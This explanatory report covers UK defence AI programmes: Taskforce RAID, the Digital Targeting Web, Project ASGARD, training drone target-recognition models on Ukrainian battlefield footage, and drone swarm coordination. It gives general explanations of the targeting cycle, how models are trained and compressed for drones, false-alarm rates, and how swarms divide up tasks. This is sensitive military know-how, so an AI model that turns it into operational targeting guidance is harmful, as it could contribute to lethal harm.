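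If this works, the taskforce might show in one sprint that a planning tool helps the Permanent Joint Headquarters. Project FRONTIER could then make the tool available to other headquarters, and the Defence AI Centre could supply people to maintain and improve it. The MOD has promised a "clear pipeline" from successful local experiments to tools for the whole department, but has not published details of how a project would move along it. That move may be the hardest part, because the tool would leave a unit with special powers and become subject to the ordinary rules.

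The centre is older than the taskforce and has a very similar purpose. It exists to "rapidly develop, deliver and scale AI projects" and to provide common services and advice, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*. DE&S, the MOD's equipment-buying organisation, described it as a federation of its own Future Capability Group, the Defence Digital Foundry and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A federation can draw on a lot of expertise, but its members have other employers and priorities. The taskforce has its own budget and reporting line, so it should find it easier to focus.

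Even so, the taskforce doesn't have full control of the people it needs. In August the MOD appointed Dan Rodenhurst as its digital chief, to lead more than 3,000 specialists from September. According to the Ministry of Defence's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*, his AI teams have a leading technical role in developing both the centre and the taskforce. Rodenhurst belongs to the National Armaments Director Group, the part of the MOD that buys and maintains equipment, while the taskforce answers to Knighton. Unless the two men agree on priorities, the taskforce's short chain of command won't save it much time.

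### Will it change how the MOD buys?

Sceptics doubt that a new unit can fix the system around it. Industry figures told Coulter that similar initiatives had struggled to change the underlying incentives. Bloxham called the taskforce "a credible attempt to move at the speed of software", but said it sits on top of a system never built for that pace. Beddis thought the MOD still could not match the people who need a product with the money to buy it. His company sells to the US Department of War, and he said start-ups like his have to follow the money. Stephen Bennington of the robotics company Q5D also thought the United States had done better at bringing new firms into defence.

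These people would all benefit if the MOD bought more from young companies, and they spoke within days of the launch, before the taskforce had much time to show results. Coulter's article doesn't identify the earlier initiatives either. But there is other evidence for their view. Four years earlier, the MOD's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) described a hypothetical soldier whose portable device recommends courses of action using information from hundreds of small drones. Much of the taskforce's work still aims to make that possible. Bowman (2025), in *The Business of AI in UK Defence and National Security*, quoted a report that found defence too often still treated AI as "a novelty". Bowman, who works for Mind Foundry, one of the start-ups in the Kyiv pilots, thinks the business side of AI is harder than the technical side.

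Investors made similar complaints about the government's wider plans. Air Street Press's *Britain's Defence Strategy* warned after the 2025 review that start-ups still found it very hard to become MOD suppliers, and that the department might return to its old habits. Resilience Media noted that the Defence Investment Plan did not directly mention start-ups, scale-ups or venture capital, though it emphasised the technologies these companies make. The omission is a rather weak sign, since the government can buy from small firms without mentioning them in the plan, and the Arondite contract shows that it sometimes buys from them.

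Knighton had anticipated the criticism. At the launch he said he was determined that the taskforce would not be "just another piece of window dressing", and recalled a delegate at an April conference complaining of hearing speakers call for urgent action for the fourth year running. He also conceded that the taskforce "won't be enough on its own" and that change across the whole department would be hard. He and Bloxham largely agree about the problem. Knighton is counting on a few quick successes to create enough momentum to change the rest of the MOD, while the sceptics doubt this will happen because they have seen too many pilots that didn't lead to wider change.

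So far there is little evidence to settle the question. On the day of the launch, Knighton said the taskforce had already sped up the delivery of AI models for underwater detection. He gave no figures, and the work does not fit neatly into any of the four challenge sets. In a parliamentary answer that UA.News reported in early December, Pollard described the taskforce's ongoing work to accelerate tools for intelligence fusion and operational planning. The MOD does not appear to have published any test results or announced that a challenge set is complete.

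A sprint that began at the launch on 10 June would end between 10 December 2026 and March 2027. The results may stay private even then, because Pollard told Parliament in February that the MOD does not routinely comment on how its AI projects perform (*Electronic Warfare*, 2026). The government has promised an annual progress report on the whole Defence Investment Plan, with the first due by July 2027.

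## How do the Digital Targeting Web and Project ASGARD find and strike targets?

The Digital Targeting Web and the Army's Project ASGARD both carry information from sensors to commanders, and commanders' orders to weapons. AI can speed up much of the searching, sorting and matching in between. British troops in Estonia already use an early version of ASGARD. The government says it has shortened the time they take to strike, but its Defence Investment Plan gives no figure. Under the plan, the full Digital Targeting Web is due in the 2030s, although the government had earlier committed to 2027.

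A sensor is anything that detects a threat or an opportunity, such as a radar, a satellite or a drone's camera. A decider, in practice a commander or headquarters staff helped by software, works out what the sensor has found and chooses a response. An effector carries out that response, and can be a gun or a missile, but also a jammer or a cyber attack, since blinding an enemy unit is sometimes enough.

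British forces already have most of the technology they need to link the three, according to *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, an October 2025 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. But the technology sits in separate systems that share data badly. The Digital Targeting Web is the MOD's attempt to connect these systems, so it isn't a single product or programme.

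The idea behind the Digital Targeting Web is more than 20 years old, and the MOD used to call it Network Enabled Capability. In a later RUSI paper, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) found that people in British defence disagree about how much difference the web will make. One senior policymaker told them that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades.

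### Where AI fits into the targeting cycle

British forces follow the six-phase targeting cycle in *AJP-3.9* (November 2021), NATO's doctrine for joint targeting. The table lists possible uses of AI in each phase. Most come from the Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, a list of problems that the MOD wants companies to solve. The entries for the first and last phases are guesses, because the MOD is less specific about them.

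| Phase | What people do | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's intent | Set the objectives, the limits and the kinds of target | Very little |
| 2. Target development | Find targets, check that attacking them would be lawful, and list them | Search sensor data for likely targets and combine reports |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Choose suitable weapons or other means and estimate unwanted effects | Match targets to effectors and compare the options |
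| 4. Commander's decision | Approve a ranked list of targets | Suggest a ranking based on risk and the aims of the mission |
| 5. Planning and execution | Write the orders, attack and monitor progress | Redirect drones to keep watch and send urgent data first |
| 6. Assessment | Judge whether the attack had the intended effect | Compare pictures from before and after |

AI can probably help most with target development, where staff sort what they find into lists. The joint target list holds valid targets, the restricted list holds valid targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, and the no-strike list holds people, places and objects that law or policy protects. Software can suggest hundreds of candidates, but under NATO's procedure a board with operations, intelligence and legal staff still has to validate them, so faster software will create a backlog unless the board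 also works faster.

How long this takes depends on the kind of target. In deliberate targeting, staff know about a target such as a bridge or a headquarters beforehand and can spend days or weeks on it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, so staff have to answer much the same questions in far less time. In October 2025 RUSI thought the MOD was concentrating on deliberate targeting, but the Challenge Book puts more weight on dynamic targeting. In one of its scenarios, British commanders in the High North have to find and strike targets quickly while an enemy disrupts their communications.

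In the same document, the Ministry of Defence is unclear about who makes the decision. It wants humans to stay "in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which, read literally, would leave the decisions to the machine. But in the scenario just below, AI makes recommendations and human operators check them, so the ministry probably meant that AI should augment human decision making.

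### One target from start to finish

In a May 2026 briefing, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) gave a simple example of how the web could work. A ground-based radar detects a vehicle that might be a tank. Its report contains a rough position and a time, but perhaps not enough detail to tell a tank from a large lorry. The web passes the report to a commander, along with the information that a nearby reconnaissance drone could take a closer look.

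The drone flies over and sends back pictures. Recognition software might label the vehicle as a tank, and an operator would check the label. NATO calls this positive identification. It requires reasonable certainty about both what the object is and where it is, since a gun crew with the wrong coordinates will hit something else even if the target was identified correctly.

Software then matches the tank to the best weapon nearby, which in POST's example could be another tank, an armed drone or artillery. Suppose the artillery could fire in two minutes, while an armed drone would need six but be more precise. If friendly soldiers are close to the target, the software might recommend the drone and show the artillery as a second choice.

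POST's example stops at this match, but its briefing elsewhere describes the web as decision support for human operators, so a person has to take the next step. In NATO doctrine, that person is a commander with "target engagement authority", which senior commanders can delegate for particular targets and levels of risk. The commander might approve the strike, ask for another look or leave the tank alone. If the commander approves, the attack drone's crew receive the coordinates and attack. The reconnaissance drone stays to show whether the attack worked, and if it didn't, the commander has to decide again.

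A real enemy would make this harder. It could use decoys or false radio signals, and several units might want the same reconnaissance drone. Tollast and colleagues examined the targets a British force would face against a Russian combined arms army, which would greatly outnumber it. One such army has 170 drone crews. Its headquarters could present another 40 to 45 targets, and it would have dozens or even scores of medium-range air defence systems. British forces could detect hundreds of possible targets from radio and radar signals alone.

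With so many targets, ranking them may matter more than finding them. Tollast and colleagues cite some evidence from Ukraine that hunting for drone crews can take sensors away from more valuable targets, such as supply hubs. A force with a very fast targeting system could keep hitting whatever was easiest to find, and so wear the enemy down without defeating it.

They also describe a faster version of POST's example, in which a drone investigates something a satellite has detected and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit. This would take seconds, with no human in the chain. The technical change is small because the same equipment could do both. The main difference is whether the software has to wait for a commander.

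### The cloud, the data and the radios

The radar, the drone, the headquarters and the gun must be able to exchange data for any of this to work. Much of that data is secret, so the MOD needs somewhere secure to store and process it. In October 2025 Pollard wrote in *Armed Forces* (2025), a parliamentary answer, that Google would provide a secret-level cloud for at least five years. The MOD aimed to make it generally available across the department in 2026. RUSI noted at about the same time that the secret cloud seemed to have missed two deadlines already.

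The MOD has been inconsistent about how the cloud relates to the web. In January 2026 Pollard wrote in *Military Intelligence* that the Google contract was separate from the Digital Targeting Web. Five months later the Defence Investment Plan called the secret cloud the web's "foundation" and listed it among the web's investments. Both statements may be true if Pollard meant only that the contract came first. Either way, a delay to the cloud is likely to delay the web.

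The systems also have to interpret each other's data. One sensor might record a vehicle as a T-72, another as a "tracked vehicle" and a third as a code number. A tank moving at 40 km/h covers more than 100 metres in ten seconds, so if two sensors' clocks differ by that much, the software could easily show one tank as two.

The MOD wants software that can translate between formats, rather than one format that every supplier must use. It also wants a master catalogue of the things that sensors might detect. Some of the standards already exist. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research arm, developed SAPIENT, which lets AI-enabled sensors work together in a network. It became a British standard in July 2023, according to Dstl's *Building the Digital Targeting Web*, and many counter-drone systems now use it. Dstl's AI Passport lets engineers plug new AI components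 into existing military equipment.

The Digital Backbone underlies all of this. The MOD is building it from 11 sets of services, according to POST. ITPro's *MoD's digital projects undermined by severe lack of tech skills, report finds* says the MOD originally hoped to have the backbone by 2025, but a National Audit Office review found that a shortage of technical staff was holding the work back.

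RUSI blamed the MOD's existing computer systems, which it described as fragmented, old and so opaque that officials don't know what they have. A new communications network for the backbone has also run late. These problems could harm the web more than any weakness in the AI, because even a good model can't use data it doesn't receive.

The connection is often worst at the front. The Army still relies on its Bowman communications system, which Project Morpheus was supposed to modernise. The MOD paused Morpheus in December 2023 after spending about £766 million, according to a letter by Pollard reported by the UK Defence Journal. Reviewers rated the wider Army communications programme red in February 2025, then raised it to amber that July after a reset. New radios and data systems across the Army would extend the ASGARD network to all its vehicles and drones, but the Defence Investment Plan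 leaves them until 2030 to 2035.

Until then, the web has to cope with bad connections. The Ministry of Defence wants software that sends the most urgent data first when bandwidth is short. If a unit loses contact, its computers should store what the sensors collect and forward it when the link returns, although the tank may have moved by then.

### Joining up the three services

Each service is building its own part of the web, and ASGARD is the Army's. It links armoured vehicles and other existing equipment with drones, AI and long-range weapons so the Army can find and strike enemy forces at greater distances. The Army calls this "recce-strike", short for reconnaissance and strike, and wants every level, from corps to platoon, to fight this way.

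The Navy's Maritime Fighting Web will connect its crewed and uncrewed vessels. From the early 2030s, for example, the government wants one uncrewed vessel to carry a radar and another to carry missiles, while a crewed ship controls both. The RAF's NEXUS passes information directly between aircraft and troops on the ground.

The benefit of joining these systems is clearest when one service finds a target that another is better placed to attack. POST imagines a warship that detects drones heading for a British base on an island. The ship destroys some of them and automatically sends its data to a headquarters, where staff confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot down the rest. Troops at the base receive the same data and prepare their air defences. When the government announced the web in May 2025, the Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber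 warfare capabilities* gave a similar example, in which a sensor in space might find a threat and an F-35 or a cyber attack would disable it.

It is less clear who can make the services cooperate. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for what the web achieves, and the National Armaments Director Group for the technology. According to RUSI, the command coordinates the work but has little power to compel anyone. RUSI thought letting each service start with its own system was essential to meeting the 2027 target but could entrench the differences the web is supposed to remove.

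### ASGARD's trials

The MOD announced ASGARD in October 2024 and had parts of it in Estonia by May 2025, which is fast for a British defence project. Healey told a RUSI conference in June 2025 that the MOD had developed and bought the systems in "well under a year", as Fiorenza reported in *UK procures thousands of UAVs* for Janes.

POST says the Army deployed a prototype on NATO's Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia in 2025. The UK government describes a May exercise called Spring Storm, which is probably the same deployment. The whole British contingent comprised more than 2,500 soldiers and 300 vehicles and spent over four weeks there. The government wrote only that "elements" of ASGARD took part, so these figures don't show how many soldiers used the system.

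By June 2026 the Forward Land Force, Britain's contingent in Estonia, was using the approach, and the government credited ASGARD with reducing the time it takes to detect, decide and strike. Its use there is a better sign than a demonstration, because troops on NATO's border have to cope with a system's faults. But the government did not give the old time, the new time or the number of tests.

The Army used the Digital Targeting Web as part of ASGARD again in May 2026, during Exercise Arrcade Strike. Rozouvan reported that hundreds of soldiers took part. The exercise shows that the Army was still developing the system a year after using it in Estonia, but not whether the system had become faster or more accurate.

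Other trials have tested different parts of the web. In Project Convergence, an exercise with allies in 2024, a human operator used AI-enabled drones to locate, disable and destroy ground targets. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has also demonstrated software that creates and assigns tasks for reconnaissance equipment as targets appear, roughly as the web does when it finds a drone to check on the tank. An MOD official told Janes in March 2026 that the UK Commando Force, which is built around the Royal Marines, had tested the first version of the web itself in Norway.

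### The contract with 26 firms

In January 2026 the MOD chose 26 companies to supply ASGARD's software over four years. They include the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing, traditional defence suppliers such as QinetiQ and Leonardo, and general technology and consulting companies such as Oracle, BT and Deloitte, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026).

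The contract is a framework, which sets terms for later orders. It usually gives each company on it a chance to win work but doesn't guarantee any, and Computer Weekly could not establish how much each firm would receive. The MOD has divided the work into five lots: data integration, "accelerators", applications, edge storage and compute, and services. Edge computing means processing data close to the front, on equipment that still works when the link to headquarters fails.

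The MOD says the framework covers the "Decide" part of the process, meaning software that helps people choose what to attack and how. The sensors and weapons come from elsewhere. This is narrower than Computer Weekly's description of the companies as developing "autonomous targeting systems". The software can still greatly influence what gets hit, since a tired officer may well accept the first option on the screen. Drone Wars UK, which alerted Computer Weekly to the contract, believes faster decisions will mean more civilian casualties.

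Having 26 suppliers should help the MOD avoid depending on one company and lets it give each job to a specialist. It also means that more firms' products have to connect, so the data standards have to work.

### Does ASGARD cut hours to minutes?

Healey said in 2025 that ASGARD connected "the sensor to the shooter in record-beating time", and the Defence Investment Plan says that strikes now take less time. Neither statement includes a baseline, and both are vaguer than the usual claim that systems like ASGARD cut targeting from hours to minutes. Both also come from the department that bought the system and wants to expand it.

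Any measured gain in speed depends on the baseline and on when timing starts and stops. Timing could start when the radar first detects the vehicle, when the drone confirms it or when the commander receives a recommendation, and stop at the order to fire or when the shell lands. A fair test would use the same start and finish, similar targets and similar crews, with and without ASGARD. It would also count wrong identifications, because checking targets less carefully can save time too.

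AI could quite plausibly make some of the steps much faster. If officers now phone several units to ask who has a gun in range, software with up-to-date data could answer in seconds. But AI can do little about a drone's flight time, which is 12 minutes for 20 km at 100 km/h, or about delays when the only suitable drone is busy. So the "hours to minutes" claim could easily be true of choosing a weapon without being true of the whole process.

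Some reports claim that American and Israeli forces carried out nearly 900 strikes on Iran in the first 12 hours of their campaign in February 2026, or about 75 an hour. Tollast and colleagues point out that this was possible only because of information gathered over decades. The figure is evidence of how quickly forces can attack targets they have prepared for, but not of how quickly they can find new ones, such as a tank that arrived that morning.

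One principle of the team that runs the Digital Targeting Web is that legal and safety checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues think this misunderstands what the checks are for, because an extra step always takes extra time. They are right about the extra time, but software could still make an existing check quicker. Searching a no-strike list by computer is faster than searching it by hand, and an officer could spend the time saved on a harder question.

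### Will the Army be ten times more lethal?

The tenfold increase in lethality is a target for the Army, and ASGARD is only one of the means of reaching it. The Strategic Defence Review promised the increase over ten years, through firepower, surveillance, autonomy, connectivity and data. The Defence Investment Plan puts more than £20 billion towards the goal, including long-range missiles and armoured vehicles, so even if the Army reaches it, the whole increase could not be credited to AI.

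The plan's chapter on the Army does not define lethality or give a baseline. Lethality could mean the number of enemy vehicles a brigade can destroy in a day, the number it can destroy per British soldier, or the distance at which it can destroy them. An army that tripled the range of its missiles but had only enough of them for a week might look much more lethal by range but barely better on another measure.

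The head of the Army has the more concrete ambition of enabling one British brigade to defeat a Russian combined arms army. Analysts could at least test this in a war game, although the result would depend heavily on their assumptions about Russian jamming and British ammunition.

Counting targets is another option. One European general told reporters he wanted to identify 3,000 a day, or one every 29 seconds. Ukraine's digital ministry says its equivalent system, DELTA, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. The two numbers measure different things, since an army can identify a target without having a weapon to hit it. Tollast and colleagues warn against aiming for a fixed number of targets in a given time. They observe that Israel and the United States struck at historic speed and scale in Gaza and Iran, but that neither campaign could yet be called a strategic victory.

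Four technology and defence companies helped fund the paper, including Leonardo, one of the 26 firms on the ASGARD framework. It's hard to see how this might have influenced the paper's verdict, because a supplier would presumably prefer a more favourable one.

### Has the 2026 version arrived?

It is unclear whether the MOD had delivered the minimum version of the web by early December 2026. In January, Pollard told Parliament that the first elements were "on course" for later in the year. Six days later, in a second answer also titled *Military Intelligence* (2026), he said that the MOD "aims" to deliver them in 2026 and would adjust its plans as necessary. The official who spoke to Janes in March promised an "incremental uplift" by the end of the year, which sounds more like an improvement to an existing system than a first delivery.

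The MOD's definition makes the deadline easy to meet. Pollard equated the minimum version with "the first elements" of the web, so the parts of ASGARD in Estonia might already count. A stricter test would be whether an Army sensor can routinely send a target to a Navy or RAF weapon through shared systems. That probably depends on the secret cloud, and at the end of June the government still expected only a minimum version of it "later in 2026".

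The Strategic Defence Review recommended delivering the Digital Targeting Web in 2027, and the government accepted all of the review's recommendations. In October 2025 RUSI understood this to mean full operational capability by the end of 2027. But the Defence Investment Plan lists "raising the Digital Targeting Web to its full operating capability" among its investments for 2030 to 2035. The MOD could still deliver a working web in 2027, but under the plan the full version would come at least two years after the date RUSI reported.

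RUSI had doubted the original timetable because the underlying networks were delayed and the teams building the web would have no dedicated money until 2027. It also complained that the MOD had set no end state or measurable outcomes. Officials had told companies only that they wanted to increase the scale, pace and precision of targeting by 2030.

The next big test should be Steadfast Defender 2027, a large NATO exercise in which Healey planned to use ASGARD. RUSI expects it to show whether the services can find and attack targets together.

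## How will Ukrainian battlefield data train British drone swarms?

Developers can use the Ukrainian data to train software to recognise tanks, guns and drones in aerial images. British companies will train their models on it inside a secure Ukrainian platform, then load the finished models onto drones. The data will probably be much less useful for training drones to work together, an ability engineers develop mostly in simulators and test flights. It may also differ too much from conditions in the Arctic and the North Atlantic, where Britain expects to use some of its swarms.

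### What the companies get, and what they owe

The Ministry of Defence wants proposals from companies in any of four areas: recognising and tracking targets, combining information from several drones, keeping a group coordinated when communications are poor, and letting the group change its routes and priorities without a central controller. Each proposal has to suit both Ukrainian and British military needs. Software for the Arctic might therefore be harder to justify to Kyiv than software that finds tanks, which would easily qualify.

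Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that allies and foreign companies had wanted this data for some time, because models need it to learn how people and machines look and behave in battle. It consists of images and video that Ukrainian drones took with daylight and thermal cameras. The MOD counts more than 6 million detections of objects such as tanks, artillery, infantry and Shahed attack drones, while Ukraine counts 5 million frames. Both figures can be right, because one frame, a still picture, can show several objects. *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a summary of a New York Times article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, says the platform holds 5 million videos. That would be a far larger collection and is probably a mistake.

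Ukraine charges nothing for the data. In return, UNIAN reported, companies must give the Ukrainian army licences for any software they develop with it. The word "licence" suggests that a British firm would still own its software, but the firm might have to supply it free to the Ukrainian army, one of its most likely customers. The licence agreement has no separate human-rights clause, according to *Ukraine mở kho hơn 5 triệu video chiến trường*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Ukrainian officials told reporters that the receiving countries are responsible for ensuring their own forces obey international treaties.

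The MOD sent applicants to an online portal and left the closing date, funding and intellectual property terms out of its press release. It expected to choose up to 12 companies within weeks, but does not appear to have named any by early December. The chosen companies cannot start until Ukraine has done its export-control checks, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that Ukraine already screens applicants to the platform for sanctions and ties to Russia.

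The competition is based on the August agreement. The two leaders promised safeguards on data, intellectual property and export controls in the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*. The declaration is not legally binding, so each side's protection will depend on the licences and national law.

Taskforce RAID, which has swarms as one of its four problems, is sponsoring another contest, easily confused with this one, for computer vision (software that interprets images) for drones in a land swarm. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice*, published on 3 September, the MOD promised to judge suppliers on how well their models perform, rather than on written proposals alone. This is probably the better way to choose, since a company can write a good proposal without having a good model. The first stage ran from 16 September to 11 October. In the second, due to end on 30 October, suppliers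 would work with military users on more realistic data. The last stage should begin in early 2027. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy on a contract-tracking site, adds a value of £2.5 million. The MOD does not mention Ukrainian data in its notice.

Britain may also use the Ukrainian data in other systems. In August, a defence source told Janes that Britain was considering it for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

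### From a labelled picture to a drone

The first step is labelling, in which a person draws a box around each object in a frame and records what it is. This is slow, and Ukraine has far more video than anyone could label. By December 2024 it had collected about two million hours, the analyst Samuel Bendett told International Policy Digest. At 25 frames a second, that is 180 billion frames, or 36,000 for every frame in the labelled collection. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so they don't all need labels, but the labelled ones have to cover many different scenes. For Brave1 Dataroom, a related platform, Ukraine gathers pictures of aerial targets in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

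Good labels will be critical to the project's success, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. If some people label burnt-out tanks as tanks and others don't, the model will learn that inconsistency.

In training, the model draws its own boxes on each frame, each with a label and a confidence score. The training program calculates a single number, the "loss", that measures how far its boxes and labels are from the human ones. It then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings, often tens of millions of them, to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers often count a box as correct if the area it shares with the human one is at least half of the total area the two cover.

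Companies have to do this in a "sandbox", an isolated computer system. UNIAN reported that it runs on a cloud service outside Ukraine and that companies have no direct access to the videos. This protects Ukrainian secrets but may make the models harder to fix, because engineers normally want to see the images a model got wrong, such as a haystack it mistook for a tank.

To test the model on unseen footage, the company should set aside whole flights rather than random frames. Otherwise the test might include a frame of a tank taken one second after a frame in the training set, and the model could score well just by memorising that tank.

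A model that runs well on a cloud server may be far too slow on a drone. At 72 km/h, a drone covers 10 metres during a half-second delay. Drones in Ukraine often use cheap microcomputers such as the Raspberry Pi, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. To make a model fit, engineers can store each setting in 8 bits instead of 32, which would shrink a 100-megabyte model to 25 megabytes. They can also delete the settings that matter least, or train a small model to imitate the large one. Shrinking a model often makes it somewhat less accurate, especially on small or distant objects, so engineers have to test it again.

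The company can then load the model into the drone's fire-control computer. According to UNIAN, a soldier picks "tanks" from a menu and launches the drone, which searches for a tank by itself, though most AI drones in use today still need a person to confirm the target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence also describes a more limited use, in which an operator finds the target and the software steers only the last part of the flight. LB.ua reported that more than 30 Ukrainian companies are training models on the platform and that three of the resulting products are already in combat.

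The model starts to go out of date when the enemy changes something. Drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three-year drone technology pact*. If a new cage changes a tank's outline, engineers have to collect and label new pictures and retrain the model. Russia has already found a way to counter some of Ukraine's AI drones, though an expert quoted by UNIAN thought such tricks might work only until the systems learn. British companies may catch up more slowly than Ukrainian soldiers would like. Ukraine updates the data regularly but has not disclosed how long it delays the release, and a one-month delay would use up most of a six-week design cycle.

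### How many of the alarms would be false?

Suppose a group of drones photographs 10,000 objects, 100 of which are tanks. The detector finds 95% of the tanks and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects as tanks.

| | Flagged as a tank | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

The person checking the results gets 194 alarms, of which 95 are tanks and 99 are false. The detector is wrong about only 1% of harmless objects, but there are 99 times as many of those as there are tanks, so false alarms outnumber the tanks it finds. Engineers call the share of tanks found "recall", which is 95% here, and the share of alarms that are correct "precision", which is 49%. A company could truthfully advertise the recall without mentioning the precision.

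The detector still saves a lot of time. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost 28 hours to check all 10,000 objects, but only about half an hour to check the 194 alarms. The checker has to reject about half the alarms, though, perhaps from blurred thermal pictures at the end of a long shift, and one of the 99 false alarms might be a tractor with a farmer in it. The checker also can't find the five missed tanks, because they didn't trigger alarms.

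Rarer targets make the problem worse. With only 10 tanks among the 10,000 objects, the same detector would produce about 100 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones. Engineers can require a higher confidence score before the detector raises an alarm, but then it will miss more tanks. That may be acceptable for a drone that attacks, while engineers can accept more false alarms from one that only scouts.

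The published figures for real models are hard to interpret for the same reason. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* reports that the head of one company that trained a combat model on the Ukrainian platform claimed a false-alarm rate below 5%. If he meant that fewer than 5% of the model's alarms were false, it is very good. If he meant that it flags just under 5% of harmless objects, it would produce almost 495 false alarms in the example above, about five for every tank it found.

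The result also depends on the test footage. If the 6 million detections come from the same 5 million frames, the average frame contains about one object. A drone on patrol mostly films empty fields, so a model could do well on the platform and still raise too many false alarms in flight. The system that Ukraine trained on this data processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, so even a very low error rate would leave its users with many detections to check.

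### What makes a group of drones a swarm?

Drones form a swarm when their own software coordinates them, so ten drones flown by ten pilots don't qualify, however closely they fly. The coordination starts with the drones sharing what each one finds.

A drone that detects a possible tank can send the others a short message instead of video, giving the type of object, position, time and confidence score. A short message is more likely to get through when the enemy is jamming the radio. Another drone can then look from a different angle. If the second drone in the example had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 tanks and one of the 99 false alarms.

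In practice, the drones' mistakes aren't independent, because a good decoy can fool both. Using different sensors helps, since a wooden tank may look real in daylight but has no warm engine for a thermal camera to detect. *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025), a competition run by the MOD's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), sought ways to combine sensors to detect this kind of deception. Its projects should last until December 2027.

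The drones also have to divide up the work. A common method is an auction, in which each drone estimates how much time or battery power it would need for a task and sends that figure to the others. The drone with the lowest estimate takes the task. If it is shot down, the others stop receiving its messages and hold the auction again, so the swarm doesn't depend on one central computer. Jamming can still split the swarm in two. Each half may then send a drone to the same place, and the software needs a rule for resolving the overlap when they reconnect.

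Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate how far it has moved by comparing one camera picture with the next. The errors add up, so a drone whose estimates are off by 2% could be 200 metres off course after 10 km. It can correct this by matching landmarks to a stored map, or by getting help from another drone with a more accurate position estimate. Ukrainian forces already use AI and computer vision to navigate under jamming, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine opens AI dataroom with real battlefield data for defense companies*. If the radios fail completely, the drones operate largely separately until they regain contact, and each has to follow a plan loaded beforehand, such as searching its own area and returning to a meeting point.

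The Ukrainian images should help a great deal with recognising targets, and perhaps with matching landmarks. They seem less useful for training drones to divide up tasks or stay coordinated, which two of the MOD's four areas cover. The MOD describes the data as images, video and sensor information, and does not mention records of how groups of drones flew together. Companies could use the footage to make their simulations more realistic, but they would still have to develop the coordination separately.

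### Software Defined Swarms

Dstl, the MOD's research arm, already has a programme for this, called Software Defined Swarms. In February 2026 it awarded the first-phase contract to a group led by Applied Intuition UK, the British arm of an American company, according to Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026). The group includes Rowden (also a partner of Taskforce RAID), SAIF Autonomy, Frazer-Nash Consultancy, Lancaster University and the drone maker Evolve Dynamics. It is building a test bed for swarms that take off from the ground and fly low. Most of the programme is classified, so the best public evidence is the group's demonstration near Usk, in south-east Wales, on 28 April.

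Eight small quadcopters took part in a scenario about a future armoured brigade. Operators directed the mission from a shipping container, which the scenario placed 80 km behind the front line, and from a vehicle-based unit much closer to it. The scenario also included larger drones that would scout far ahead and pass what they found to the small ones and to troops, but these didn't fly because the test area was too small to need them.

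The programme aims to let one person supervise many drones, but the demonstration didn't fully test this because each drone had its own pilot standing by. Guy Hennings Haahr, who leads the company's work on land systems, told Janes that this was a safety requirement for the day and would not apply in a real operation. That is reasonable, but it would be useful to know how often the pilots had to step in. He also said there should be no limit to the number of drones in a swarm, which seems optimistic. If every drone exchanges messages with every other, 8 drones need 28 links and 100 drones need 4,950. A large swarm would have to split into smaller groups or restrict what each drone sends.

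The engineers do much of their work in simulation, where they can run thousands of trials faster than real time and fix basic faults before paying for time on a test range. The results depend on how accurate the simulator's assumptions are about wind, jamming and the enemy, and Ukrainian experience could improve those assumptions. But there is no sign yet that the programme uses the Avengers data, and Dstl awarded the contract six months before Britain secured access to it.

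### Would the models work in the Arctic or at sea?

A model learns whatever helps it tell targets from the background in its training images, including details that have little to do with the targets. If most of the tanks in the Ukrainian footage are parked beside trees or have left tracks in mud, the model may rely on the trees and mud, and it will then do worse in places without them. Engineers call this problem domain shift.

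The platform includes pictures of tanks in winter, so a model trained on Ukrainian data would be partly prepared for the Arctic. But in the far north the sun may not rise for weeks, trees are scarce and armies paint their vehicles white. A vehicle that has stood all night in extreme cold may be almost invisible to a thermal camera. Suppose the detector in the earlier example found only 80% of the tanks there and wrongly flagged 3% of the other objects. It would produce 80 true alarms and 297 false ones, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. These error rates are invented, and neither government appears to have published a test of a Ukrainian-trained model in the Arctic or at sea.

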